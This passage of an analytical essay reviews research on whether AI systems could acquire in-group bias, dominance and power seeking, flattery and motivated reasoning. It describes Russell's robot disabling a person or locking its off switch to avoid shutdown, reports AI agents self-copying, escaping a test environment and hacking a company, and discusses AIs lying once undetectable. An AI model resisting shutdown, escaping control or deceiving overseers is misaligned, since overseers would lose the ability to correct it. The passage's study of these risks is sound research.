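*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) modelled reputation instead of war. Its 100 agents took part in 5,000 encounters per generation, and in each one an agent decided whether to donate, losing 0.7 for every 1 the recipient gained. Donating improved an agent's reputation, and refusing harmed it unless the other agent had a worse reputation. Each agent also had a prejudice level between 0 and 1, which determined how much it marked down the reputation of outsiders.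 Agents with the same inherited trait and the same level of prejudice formed a group.

For example, an agent with a reputation of 3 and a prejudice level of 0.5 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. It marks the outsider down to 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. Under the rule that came to dominate, agents helped anyone whose reputation was at least as good as their own, so this agent refuses to help. Its own group considers the refusal justified and does not penalise it. Its reputation with everyone else falls, but this hardly matters if it rarely needs their help.

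All the agents began without prejudice. Within 10,000 generations, many were strongly prejudiced, dealt mostly with their own group and copied its members. Cooperation also became common, but almost entirely inside groups. When the experimenters made agents deal mostly with outsiders, prejudice stayed low, because a bad reputation outside the group then did an agent more harm. Copying successful agents from the whole population also reduced prejudice. Depending on the mixture of contact and copying, a society could reach a cooperation level of 0.7 with average prejudice below 0.1 or above 0.6. Once every agent was prejudiced, prejudice was much harder to remove. It fell only if agents dealt mostly with outsiders, and it fell further when there were more kinds of agent.

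Whitaker and colleagues suggest that populations of autonomous machines could develop prejudice in this way, since their agents needed very little intelligence. That seems right for machines that depend on one another's help and copy whichever does best. But in all three simulations, the programmers gave the agents visible groups and the ability to treat insiders and outsiders differently. The results show that favouritism can spread under these conditions, but not that an AI would invent the groups itself.

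An AI could easily acquire in-group bias through ordinary learning. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) traces favouritism to seeing outsiders as all alike. A purchasing AI with no feelings about foreigners could make this mistake because it has too little information about them. If it has dealt with hundreds of local firms and two foreign ones, it may judge each local firm on its record but count one foreign firm's late delivery against every other foreign firm.

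### Whom would an AI treat as its own?

Favouritism among AIs could be harmless if it only made one delivery robot give way to another, but it would be far worse if AIs sided with one another against people. Byrnes describes the general problem as getting the "moral circle" right, meaning the set of beings whose feelings matter to someone.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that people begin with innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably make us respond to our families as people and leave out bacteria, but they do little to determine how we respond to anything in between. Some people care about flies, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change his mind after his friends start worrying about them.

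The detectors can therefore lead a mind to deny concern to beings that deserve it, as slave owners did, or to give it to things that don't, such as teddy bears. Byrnes's real example of misplaced concern is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. An AI that made these errors might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or might spend money on the comfort of teddy bears while people went without.

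Sympathy can also fail when someone knows that the sufferer is a person. *Social drives 1* lists five ways this can happen: the observer may not think about the sufferer at all, may think of him without seeing him as a person, may see him as an enemy, may see him as unimportant, or may believe he is doing fine.

Some of these mistakes are motivated. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so people learn to avoid thinking about it. A man who finds his mother's nursing home distressing may visit less often, and may also decide that she no longer knows who is there or that she is happier than she looks. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to suffering. He thinks people do so partly because they enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion, and partly because anxiety holds their attention. He adds that love and a general interest in people probably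 help.

An engineer who gave an AI Sympathy Reward alone would therefore also give it a reason to avoid evidence of suffering. Suppose such an AI manages a hospital's waiting list and reads patients' letters. It could reduce its displeasure by getting the patients treated sooner or, more easily, by no longer opening their letters. Making the AI examine unwelcome evidence at fixed times, the remedy for motivated reasoning, might help here too, but the AI could still decide that the patients were exaggerating.

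### AIs raised among AIs

Some proposals for human-like AI involve training many AIs together in a simulated world, in the hope that they will develop social instincts as our ancestors did. In an exchange with Cannell, Byrnes objected that these AIs would develop social instincts towards one another and not necessarily towards people. They might later treat humans as members of their group, as outsiders, or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes did not think anyone could predict which. People are similarly inconsistent in their concern for animals, since someone who dotes on a dog may also work on a factory farm.

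Cannell thought the worry was overdone. He expected the simulations to contain realistic humans, and he pointed out that people readily see minds in animals and even in lifeless objects. He argued that it would be odd if an AI that had grown up among simulated people failed to recognise real ones.

This is a fair reply to the fear that AIs would see humans as objects, but it doesn't address the fear that they would see humans as an out-group. Soldiers know that the enemy are people and still fight them. An AI might also meet humans mainly as text, with no face, voice or walk for a detector copied from the human mind to respond to, while the AIs it worked with might have all three.

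An AI that inherited in-group bias would not necessarily draw the line between humans and machines, because people don't always draw it there. *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* describes experiments in which people shared tokens with humans and artificial agents. In one condition, participants gave more to the artificial agents in their own group than to the humans in it. If shared group membership can matter more to people than shared species, the same might be true of a human-like AI. For example, an AI that worked with a team of nurses might favour them over a rival hospital's AI.

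The basketball experiment and the simulations both suggest that how an AI treats people depends a lot on whom it works with and needs. An AI that mostly trades with other AIs and learns from them would be like Whitaker's inward-looking agents, who were harmed little by a bad reputation among outsiders. One that depended on human cooperation would have a reason to treat people well, but only while the dependence lasted, so regular contact is a poor substitute for concern that doesn't depend on what the AI gains.

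### What each route would pass on

A whole brain emulation would inherit the original person's tendency to favour an in-group, along with that person's existing loyalties. A copy of a devoted father would start out devoted to his children. Over the years it might come to feel closer to other emulations, as emigrants can come to feel at home in a new country.

A brain-like AI without human social drives would not inherit in-group bias, but it would not inherit concern for anyone either. If its makers added Byrnes's social circuit, the AI would probably also inherit the readiness to take sides, because the circuit distinguishes friends from enemies. Leaving out the pleasure in an enemy's suffering would not make the AI impartial, since most of the bias humans show in experiments consists of favouring insiders. The boundary of the AI's concern would depend on the detectors its makers chose and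 on whom it interacted with. They could choose detectors that respond to humans, but they would still have to make sure that the AI did not learn to exclude people from its concern.

AIs could also develop favouritism without inheriting it from humans. This is likely wherever they can recognise groups, deal mostly with their own group and imitate its most successful members. The groups might be AIs and humans, or one company's AIs and another's. Developers have some control over these conditions, and judging by the simulations, it is better to act early, before prejudice becomes widespread.

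A language model could learn from human writing both to take sides and which sides to take, mostly those of human nations, parties and religions. Researchers have begun to test models for such bias. Human authors seldom take the side of machines, which may make a model less inclined to favour other AIs, but they have written many stories in which machines unite against people, which may have the opposite effect.

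## Dominance and the effects of power

In many of those stories the machines unite to rule. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that real machines would have no such ambition. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise in rank and leave more offspring. But intelligence is only a means to a goal. Evolution gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing, and AI never evolved. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

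### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a thought experiment in an online exchange, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. However small that risk is, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will stop the robot first. The robot then expects 9.9 points if it leaves the person alone and 10 if it disables them. It would choose to disable them even without hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. This is an example of instrumental convergence, because almost any other errand would give the robot the same reason to press the button.

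LeCun replied that the robot would have no further reason to survive once the coffee arrived. He said its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give it an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to stop the first, would win. Zador added that killing people is risky because they would retaliate. In the example, a 2 per cent chance that retaliation stops the robot would lower the value of disabling the person to 9.8, so the robot would leave the person alone.

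A safeguard that took away 5 points for harming anyone would deter the robot more strongly. But the robot may have other options. Leaving retaliation aside, they compare like this:

| The robot's plan | No safeguard | 5 points off for harming a person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Disable the person | 10 | 5 |
| Lock the door to the off switch | 10 | 10 |

Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field round its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that we want to prevent that too. Designers could also penalise locked doors, but another participant, Richard Mallah, pointed out that there are too many such exceptions to list.

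LeCun's point about the delivered coffee applies to a single errand but not to a standing order to keep an office supplied. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, as an example of correcting mistakes later. Russell thought this proved his case, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. The correction worked, but Facebook's software could not resist it. A robot that could plan might resist, because adopting a new objective would make it achieve less of its current one.

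LeCun also said that goals adopted as a means to other goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. As evidence, he said that orangutans, which are not social animals, show no urge to dominate. But an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others, so orangutans are a poor test of the claim.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that nobody in the debate had asked how likely it is, across the objectives an AI might have, that seeking power is the best plan or that training teaches the AI to seek it. In 2021 he and his colleagues proved that in decision problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep one's options open. But trained systems don't always find the best plan, so the theorem does not show what a real AI will learn.

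Zador and LeCun denied that AI would have a copied drive for dominance, while Russell argued that it could seek power as a means to other goals. These are largely different routes to seeking power, so both sides could be right. LeCun's confidence also depends on his expectation that nobody will build robots with human drives such as hunger, reproduction or the desire for power. But a whole brain emulation would have those drives, and CLARION's designers deliberately included "Dominance and Power". Either kind of AI could want power both as a means to other goals and because it had a humanlike drive for it. Zador and LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason not to copy this part of the human mind.

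### The biology of dominance

Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In mice, researchers have traced parts of it to specific brain circuits. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a small region of the hypothalamus, and male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Lin's laboratory later found that male mice will learn to poke a port with their noses for the chance to attack a weaker male, so attacking can be rewarding in itself.

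Rank depends partly on the cortex. Hailan Hu's group placed mice head-on in a narrow tube, where the lower-ranking mouse usually backs out. When the experimenters activated cells in the prefrontal cortex of a low-ranking mouse, it pushed forward and usually won. Mice that won several times this way tended to keep their new rank without further stimulation. In Byrnes's terms, the attack circuit belongs to the Steering Subsystem and the prefrontal cells to the Learning Subsystem. A brain-like AI with only the brain's learning rules would have no urge to attack, but it might still learn from winning to push harder.

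Testosterone appears to be less closely tied to human aggression than its reputation suggests. In 2010 Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues gave about 120 women either testosterone or a placebo before a bargaining game. Women who received the hormone made fairer offers, but those who believed they had received it, rightly or wrongly, made less fair ones. In a 2016 experiment by Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues, men given testosterone punished unfair offers more, but they also rewarded generous ones more. A 2020 analysis of many studies found only a very weak link between people's natural testosterone levels and aggression, and no clear effect on aggression from giving people the hormone. Testosterone may make people care more about their standing, which they can raise by generosity as well as by force. If so, adjusting the effects of testosterone alone would be a poor way to give an AI human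 ambition without human aggression.

### What power does to people

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power makes people pursue rewards more freely and pay less attention to threats and to other people's interests. Some of the best-known evidence for ideas like this has failed to replicate. In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, people who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their own foreheads so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others. Ten years later, a collaboration of more than 20 research sites repeated the experiment and found almost no difference. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in a "power pose" raised testosterone, but a repeat with 200 people found that the pose made people feel more powerful without affecting their hormones or behaviour.

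Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues reported in 2015 on games in which leaders decided how much they and their followers earned. Some options gave the leader more but reduced the group's total. Leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and more freedom of choice. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but power affected them too. Leaders with both high testosterone and a lot of power behaved worst.

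These results suggest that power partly reveals people's motives, since honest leaders started out better, and that something also changes as people use it, though not necessarily their motives. A leader may discover that taking more has no consequences, just as the AI adviser in the restaurant example could turn from honesty to manipulation without wanting anything new. For an engineer, whether motives change matters less than when misconduct appears. A short test in which an AI receives power and behaves well would be reassuring if power only revealed existing motives, but much less so if misconduct took time to develop, as it did among some of these leaders.

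### Hierarchies that nobody programmed

Artificial agents can form a pecking order without any drive for rank. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents each. The agents met in random pairs and played Chicken, a game in which each player either attacks or yields. Each agent had its own neural network and could see only which agent it was facing. The rewards to an agent were:

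| | The other yields | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent yields | 0 | −2 |
| The agent attacks | 5 | −10 |

If the other agent attacks with probability *p*, attacking earns 5 − 15*p* points on average and yielding earns −2*p*. Attacking is therefore better only if *p* is below 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Suppose that by chance one agent begins to attack another half the time. The victim loses 2.5 points on average by fighting back and only 1 by yielding, so it learns to yield. Attacking it then earns even more, and a chance difference becomes a lasting pattern in which one agent attacks and the other yields.

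Every population developed a stable hierarchy, but which agent ranked highest was arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The hierarchies depended on agents recognising one another, and relationships weakened as the experimenters made identification less reliable. The hierarchies could also outlast their members. When beginners took the places of four of the six original members, they typically reproduced 80 per cent of the old relationships among themselves, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The two remaining members in effect enforced the old order by attacking any agent whose place had ranked below theirs.

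Rachum and colleagues compare their agents with hens and mice, which also tend to keep their rank once they have it. But the game gave agents only two choices and always rewarded high rank, and the agents valued rank only for the points it brought. The experiment shows that AIs without a drive for dominance can still come to dominate one another when they repeatedly compete for things they can't share. It provides little evidence about whether they would try to dominate people.

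Later studies are harder to interpret. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) also simulates a hierarchy, but its agents have a built-in level of social standing that rises when they lead, so the programmers supplied part of the result. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let language-model agents choose their own connections. A few agents became central, and in some applications they were not the most capable. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), up to 60 agents competed for energy and could attack one another, but only those running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human rivalry, so this behaviour may not come from competition alone. Their grasp of rank may also be shallow. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports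 that models respond to explicit instructions about authority without the deeper social reasoning that people bring to it.

### Would selection breed selfish AIs?

Rachum's agents learned to dominate within their own lifetimes. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selfishness could also build up over generations of AI. Evolution by natural selection requires only that individuals vary, some leave more successors than others, and successors inherit their traits. AI systems meet all three conditions, and Hendrycks expects competition between companies and countries to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power.

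The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing, so the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. At present, developers decide which AIs have successors, and they have strong reason to reject those that show signs of selfishness. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and selection would then favour whatever survived. Boudry and Friederich accept that this would be very dangerous, and that even domesticated AIs might not be safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

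They add that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, and cite aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer as customers or regulators demanded it. But a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI that gradually gained more access than its work required might please its customers for years. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand its workings far less well.

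In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their objection to comparing AIs with farm animals. Developers select AIs for intelligence, which helps with escape, whereas breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that don't. Imperfect control also favours AIs that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

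For example, suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of an AI, of which 20 tend to take permissions they should not have. The company removes the 18 that its tests catch, leaving 2 among 982. If it then picked at random, it would have a 0.2 per cent chance of choosing one of the two. But it picks the version that gets the most work done, and extra permissions help with that, so the chance could be far higher. The company could therefore end up with an AI that exceeds its authority without anyone wanting one and without any AI escaping.

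Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves, and an AI agent with access to a company's computers can do much more. He argued more convincingly against the claim that AI development is already close to uncontrolled evolution, because even agents that rewrite their own code, such as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, have successors only if they do well on tests that people set.

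In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who had issued the warning, responded that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures easy to miss. They also pointed out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security holes. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that dog breeders also managed for thousands of years without understanding what went on inside the animal. He thinks the main mistake is treating an AI's narrow, programmed goals as if they were evolved drives, because an AI that nobody is using will just wait. His readers objected that AI agents already pursue goals on their own for long periods, and one cited an incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

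Such a break-out fits Russell's argument, in which an AI breaks rules because that helps with its task. It doesn't show that selection has made AIs selfish, and Boudry is right to keep the two questions apart. Both sides of the evolution debate would ban the release of self-replicating AI. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

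Copying human drives would weaken Boudry and Friederich's case. They object that it is circular to argue that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, because the AI would have to be selfish already. But an emulation of an ambitious person could be selfish from the start. Its makers would be starting with something more like a wolf than a dog, and the emulation would understand how it was being selected.

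### If nobody could catch it

An AI might behave well only because people could catch it misbehaving. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist argue about whether an AI would still be honest and respect norms if it were far more powerful than people.

The pessimist argues that fear of discovery, which Byrnes once took to be the reason for his own honesty, prevents lying only while discovery is possible. A much more capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover. The optimist replies that people can feel pride without an audience. Someone who tries to live up to a cartoon hero cannot gain anything by brainwashing the hero, because the hero does not exist.

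The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional support from real approval and shame, since people's behaviour deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's government detained opponents without trial, so not everyone would accept the example. The optimist also suggests that if people need occasional correction, programmers might find the responsible feature of the brain and change it in an AI.

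Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if an AI acquires them in the right way. The most promising way he identifies is the desire-first path, in which a love of understanding leads to pride in honesty. Fear of discovery would not be enough, because a ruthless AI would wait until it had a better plan.

One of his readers, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, proposed a different protection, making AIs averse to risk. Suppose a guaranteed payment gives an AI 90 per cent of the satisfaction it would get from ruling the world, and a failed rebellion gives it none. It will then rebel only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. This could restrain an AI roughly as strong as its makers, but not one that was certain to win, because rebelling would carry no risk.

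The most serious objection to Byrnes's conclusion is what he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma, which is about whether an AI's gut feelings should keep changing with experience. If they do, the prediction-error rule could gradually weaken its reluctance to lie. If the thought of lying starts at −10, and each lie that does the AI no harm reduces that bad feeling by a tenth of its current strength, the feeling is down to about −1.2 after 20 such lies. An AI that never lied would not lose its reluctance through experience, but it might lose it by imagining the lies and correctly predicting that they would do it no harm. Programmers could instead freeze the AI's gut feelings, but its reactions would then be poorly suited to new technologies and ideas.

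Byrnes leans towards letting the feelings change, and hopes that the AI would foresee the danger and protect the values it cared about. The AI would have to notice those values eroding while it still cared enough to stop it. The 2015 experiment is not encouraging, since the leaders' honesty did not protect them. Whole brain emulation would not avoid the problem either. An emulation of a scrupulous person would have learned its scruples among people who could catch it lying, and those scruples might not last once it could easily outwit everyone around it.

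## Human motives absorbed from human text

A language model's network has little in common with a brain, and nobody programs human drives into it. If a model flatters people or takes sides, it must have learned to do so in training. Language models therefore offer a test of whether an AI can acquire human flaws from data alone.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Its errors are smallest when its probabilities match what writers do. If writers follow "my rival's new book is" with an insult 70 per cent of the time, the model does best by giving an insult a 70 per cent probability, so it learns to predict their spite. It may also learn to represent the emotions behind the words. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026)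 points out that a frustrated customer words things differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents frustration will better predict the customer's next message. Developers then train the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the assistant would do in every situation, and the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

This later training often relies on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the predicted approval becomes the model's reward. Imagine that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. In the standard mathematical treatment, training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

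(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Take a model that used to flatter half the time. If β is 0.5, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1 and the model flatters in 69 per cent of answers. If β is 0.1, they rise to about 58 to 1, or 98 per cent. A mild human weakness for flattery can become a nearly constant habit in the machine, without anyone copying Byrnes's Approval Reward.

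### Groups and teams

Language models have absorbed the way people write about "us" and "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from each of 77 models. Among the 56 models that could simply continue those words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are". For example, if 30 per cent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 per cent of the "We are" sentences would be. Human sentences from the web showed the same bias, with odds 68 and 70 per cent higher respectively.

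The experimenters also trained three families of models further on social media posts by American Republicans and Democrats, and the two figures rose from 86 and 83 per cent to 361 and 550 per cent. When they removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the posts before training, a small GPT-2 model ended up about as biased as it had been before the extra training, or less. This is good evidence that the bias came from the text. But "we" in these sentences means whatever group the imagined writer belongs to, and a model can learn how partisans talk without acquiring their loyalty to a party.

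How models divide resources is more revealing. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) adapted Tajfel's experiments for fifteen OpenAI and three Claude models. Eight agents joined two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. It then made a series of separate choices under controlled conditions.

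Tajfel's boys could not keep any of the money they divided. When Chen's agents could not keep points either, a group label added 6.2 points to the insider's lead over the outsider in GPT-4.1 mini. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the label added only 1.8. The effect shrank by about 2 to 7 points in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large. People also favour insiders when they have to give something up to be generous, so the human bias seems more robust than the one a label alone produces in these models.

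Once giving had a cost, the agents' past mattered more than the label. Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented records of how the groups had behaved, and measured the insider's points minus the outsider's:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | The agent's group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
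| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most of these agents followed their group's custom, even when the custom was to favour outsiders. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own. In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but its groups had started with even splits, so fairness was the only custom it encountered. It became partisan when given an invented history of favouritism.

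Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed in-group disposition in this task. This is partly reassuring, but a model that passes a fairness test on its own could still become biased after joining a biased group. Of the fifteen OpenAI models, the eleven stronger ones gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to an insider who had been stingy, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

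Chen's groups contained only AI agents. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) uses a similar allocation task to study whether agents treat people as outsiders, and describes a bias that depends on what the agents believe. If that is right, telling an agent whom it is dealing with could affect the bias as much as its training does.

Working in a group can also change how agents behave. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, some set in an AI consultancy. The teams served business goals better but were less aligned. One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for the others to deal with.

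People in groups often check for faults less because they expect others to do it, but finding this in teams of AIs would be weak evidence that they inherited it from humans. If a lone agent checks for a certain fault 90 per cent of the time, and each of four teammates checks only 30 per cent of the time because the others might do it, the chance that anyone checks is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Any workers who divide a task and expect others to look for faults could check less reliably as a team than one of them would alone, whatever they had read.

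### A taste for machine-written prose

A model might also favour other AIs without knowing it is dealing with them. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models saw each pair in both orders. The models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89 per cent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 per cent against 61) and films (70 against 58).

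Laurito and colleagues warn that AI assistants could discriminate against people who can't or won't pay for AI help with their writing. The study had only 13 human judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result doesn't show solidarity among machines, since nobody told the models who had written what.

If models were loyal to their own kind, one might expect each to favour its own text most. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing the data, adjusting for how much all five models favoured each one's prose and how much each favoured machine prose in general. Models chose their own text over the human version about 2 percentage points more often than these factors predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. Żatuchin declares an interest, running a company that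 measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data come from Laurito's public records.

The better explanation is a shared preference for familiar text. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. People also tend to like what is familiar, but here the familiar style is that of machine-written text, so the models are not copying a human preference for human writing.

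The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ. If a newer model preferred its own report to a better one by a person, that would look like vanity, but a preference for familiar prose could have the same effect. Experimenters could distinguish the two by asking the model to compare the person's report with a worse one by another model. A vain model would choose the person's report, while one that preferred machine prose would still choose the worse one.

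### Dissonance and excuses

People sometimes come to believe what they have argued for. To see whether a language model would do the same, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him on four seven-point questions. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In the larger of two experiments, with 900 runs, half of the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The others said it could choose freely, but hinted that one kind would be more useful. The ratings, in standard deviations from the average, were:

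| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neither | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Choice matters because, in cognitive dissonance theory, people change their minds to justify what they think they did freely. Someone ordered to write the essay has nothing to justify. Lehr and colleagues take the larger gap under free choice as a sign that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate 600 of the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the gap.

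But about three-quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice. Cummins and colleagues report in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that GPT-4o's ratings also move toward the view in an essay it did not write. Praise for Putin earlier in a conversation seems to make further praise more likely, whoever wrote it. Lehr and colleagues say in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they can answer this objection with new data, and that they only ever claimed GPT-4o mimics dissonance. Cummins's finding explains the overall shift better than it explains the extra shift under free choice.

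That extra shift may come from text as well. Psychology textbooks have described this experiment for decades, and Lehr's prompt used the typical instructions. Since the largest attempt to reproduce the human effect failed, GPT-4o may have been following the textbook account rather than how people actually behave. The effect also seems to depend on the set-up. In the simulated experiments of *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), a minimal language-model actor with no built-in psychological theory never changed its attitude.

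There is firmer evidence that reward can teach a model to make excuses. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained five versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B. One learned to comply with harmful requests, and the other four learned to recommend risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively. In each of ten rounds of training, the model wrote 16 answers to every question, writing out its reasoning before each, and learned from the best and the worst.

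The experimenters then gave each version a set of written principles that demanded the opposite of what it had learned. As training progressed, the models broke the principles more often and twisted them more to justify doing so. One model wrote in its reasoning that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and lead to change. A larger model scored how honest the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the experimenters scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the larger model's.

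The bias worked in both directions. A model trained to be cautious found reasons why caution satisfied a demand for risk, and one trained to take risks did the reverse. Similarly, the debaters came to believe whichever side they had drawn. Howe and Carroll's main prompt made excuses easy by asking the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles. Without that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily. The models probably learned from human writing what a good excuse sounds like, but the reward determined what they made excuses for, so this flaw arose mainly through learning.

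### Flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues recall that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints from users about its flattery. Their own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, found subtler problems. The model rarely flattered people outrageously, but when a user described flickering lights as messages from a dead grandfather, it first said how meaningful the pattern was, then very gently suggested another explanation.

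A model can agree with someone without trying to please them. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates three tendencies in conversations between models: returning to a default opinion on the topic, staying close to the view of whoever spoke first, and agreeing with any statement in the prompt. A model with the third tendency might agree that a tax is fair and, when asked separately, that it is unfair, whereas a flatterer would agree only with the user's view. A test that shows a model one opinion and counts how often it agrees therefore cannot distinguish flattery from a general tendency to agree.

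### Emotions that change behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for the causes of such behaviour in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity on the stories about it and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a vector, a direction in the model's activity, that represents the emotion. Experimenters can "steer" the model by adding some of this vector to its activity or subtracting some.

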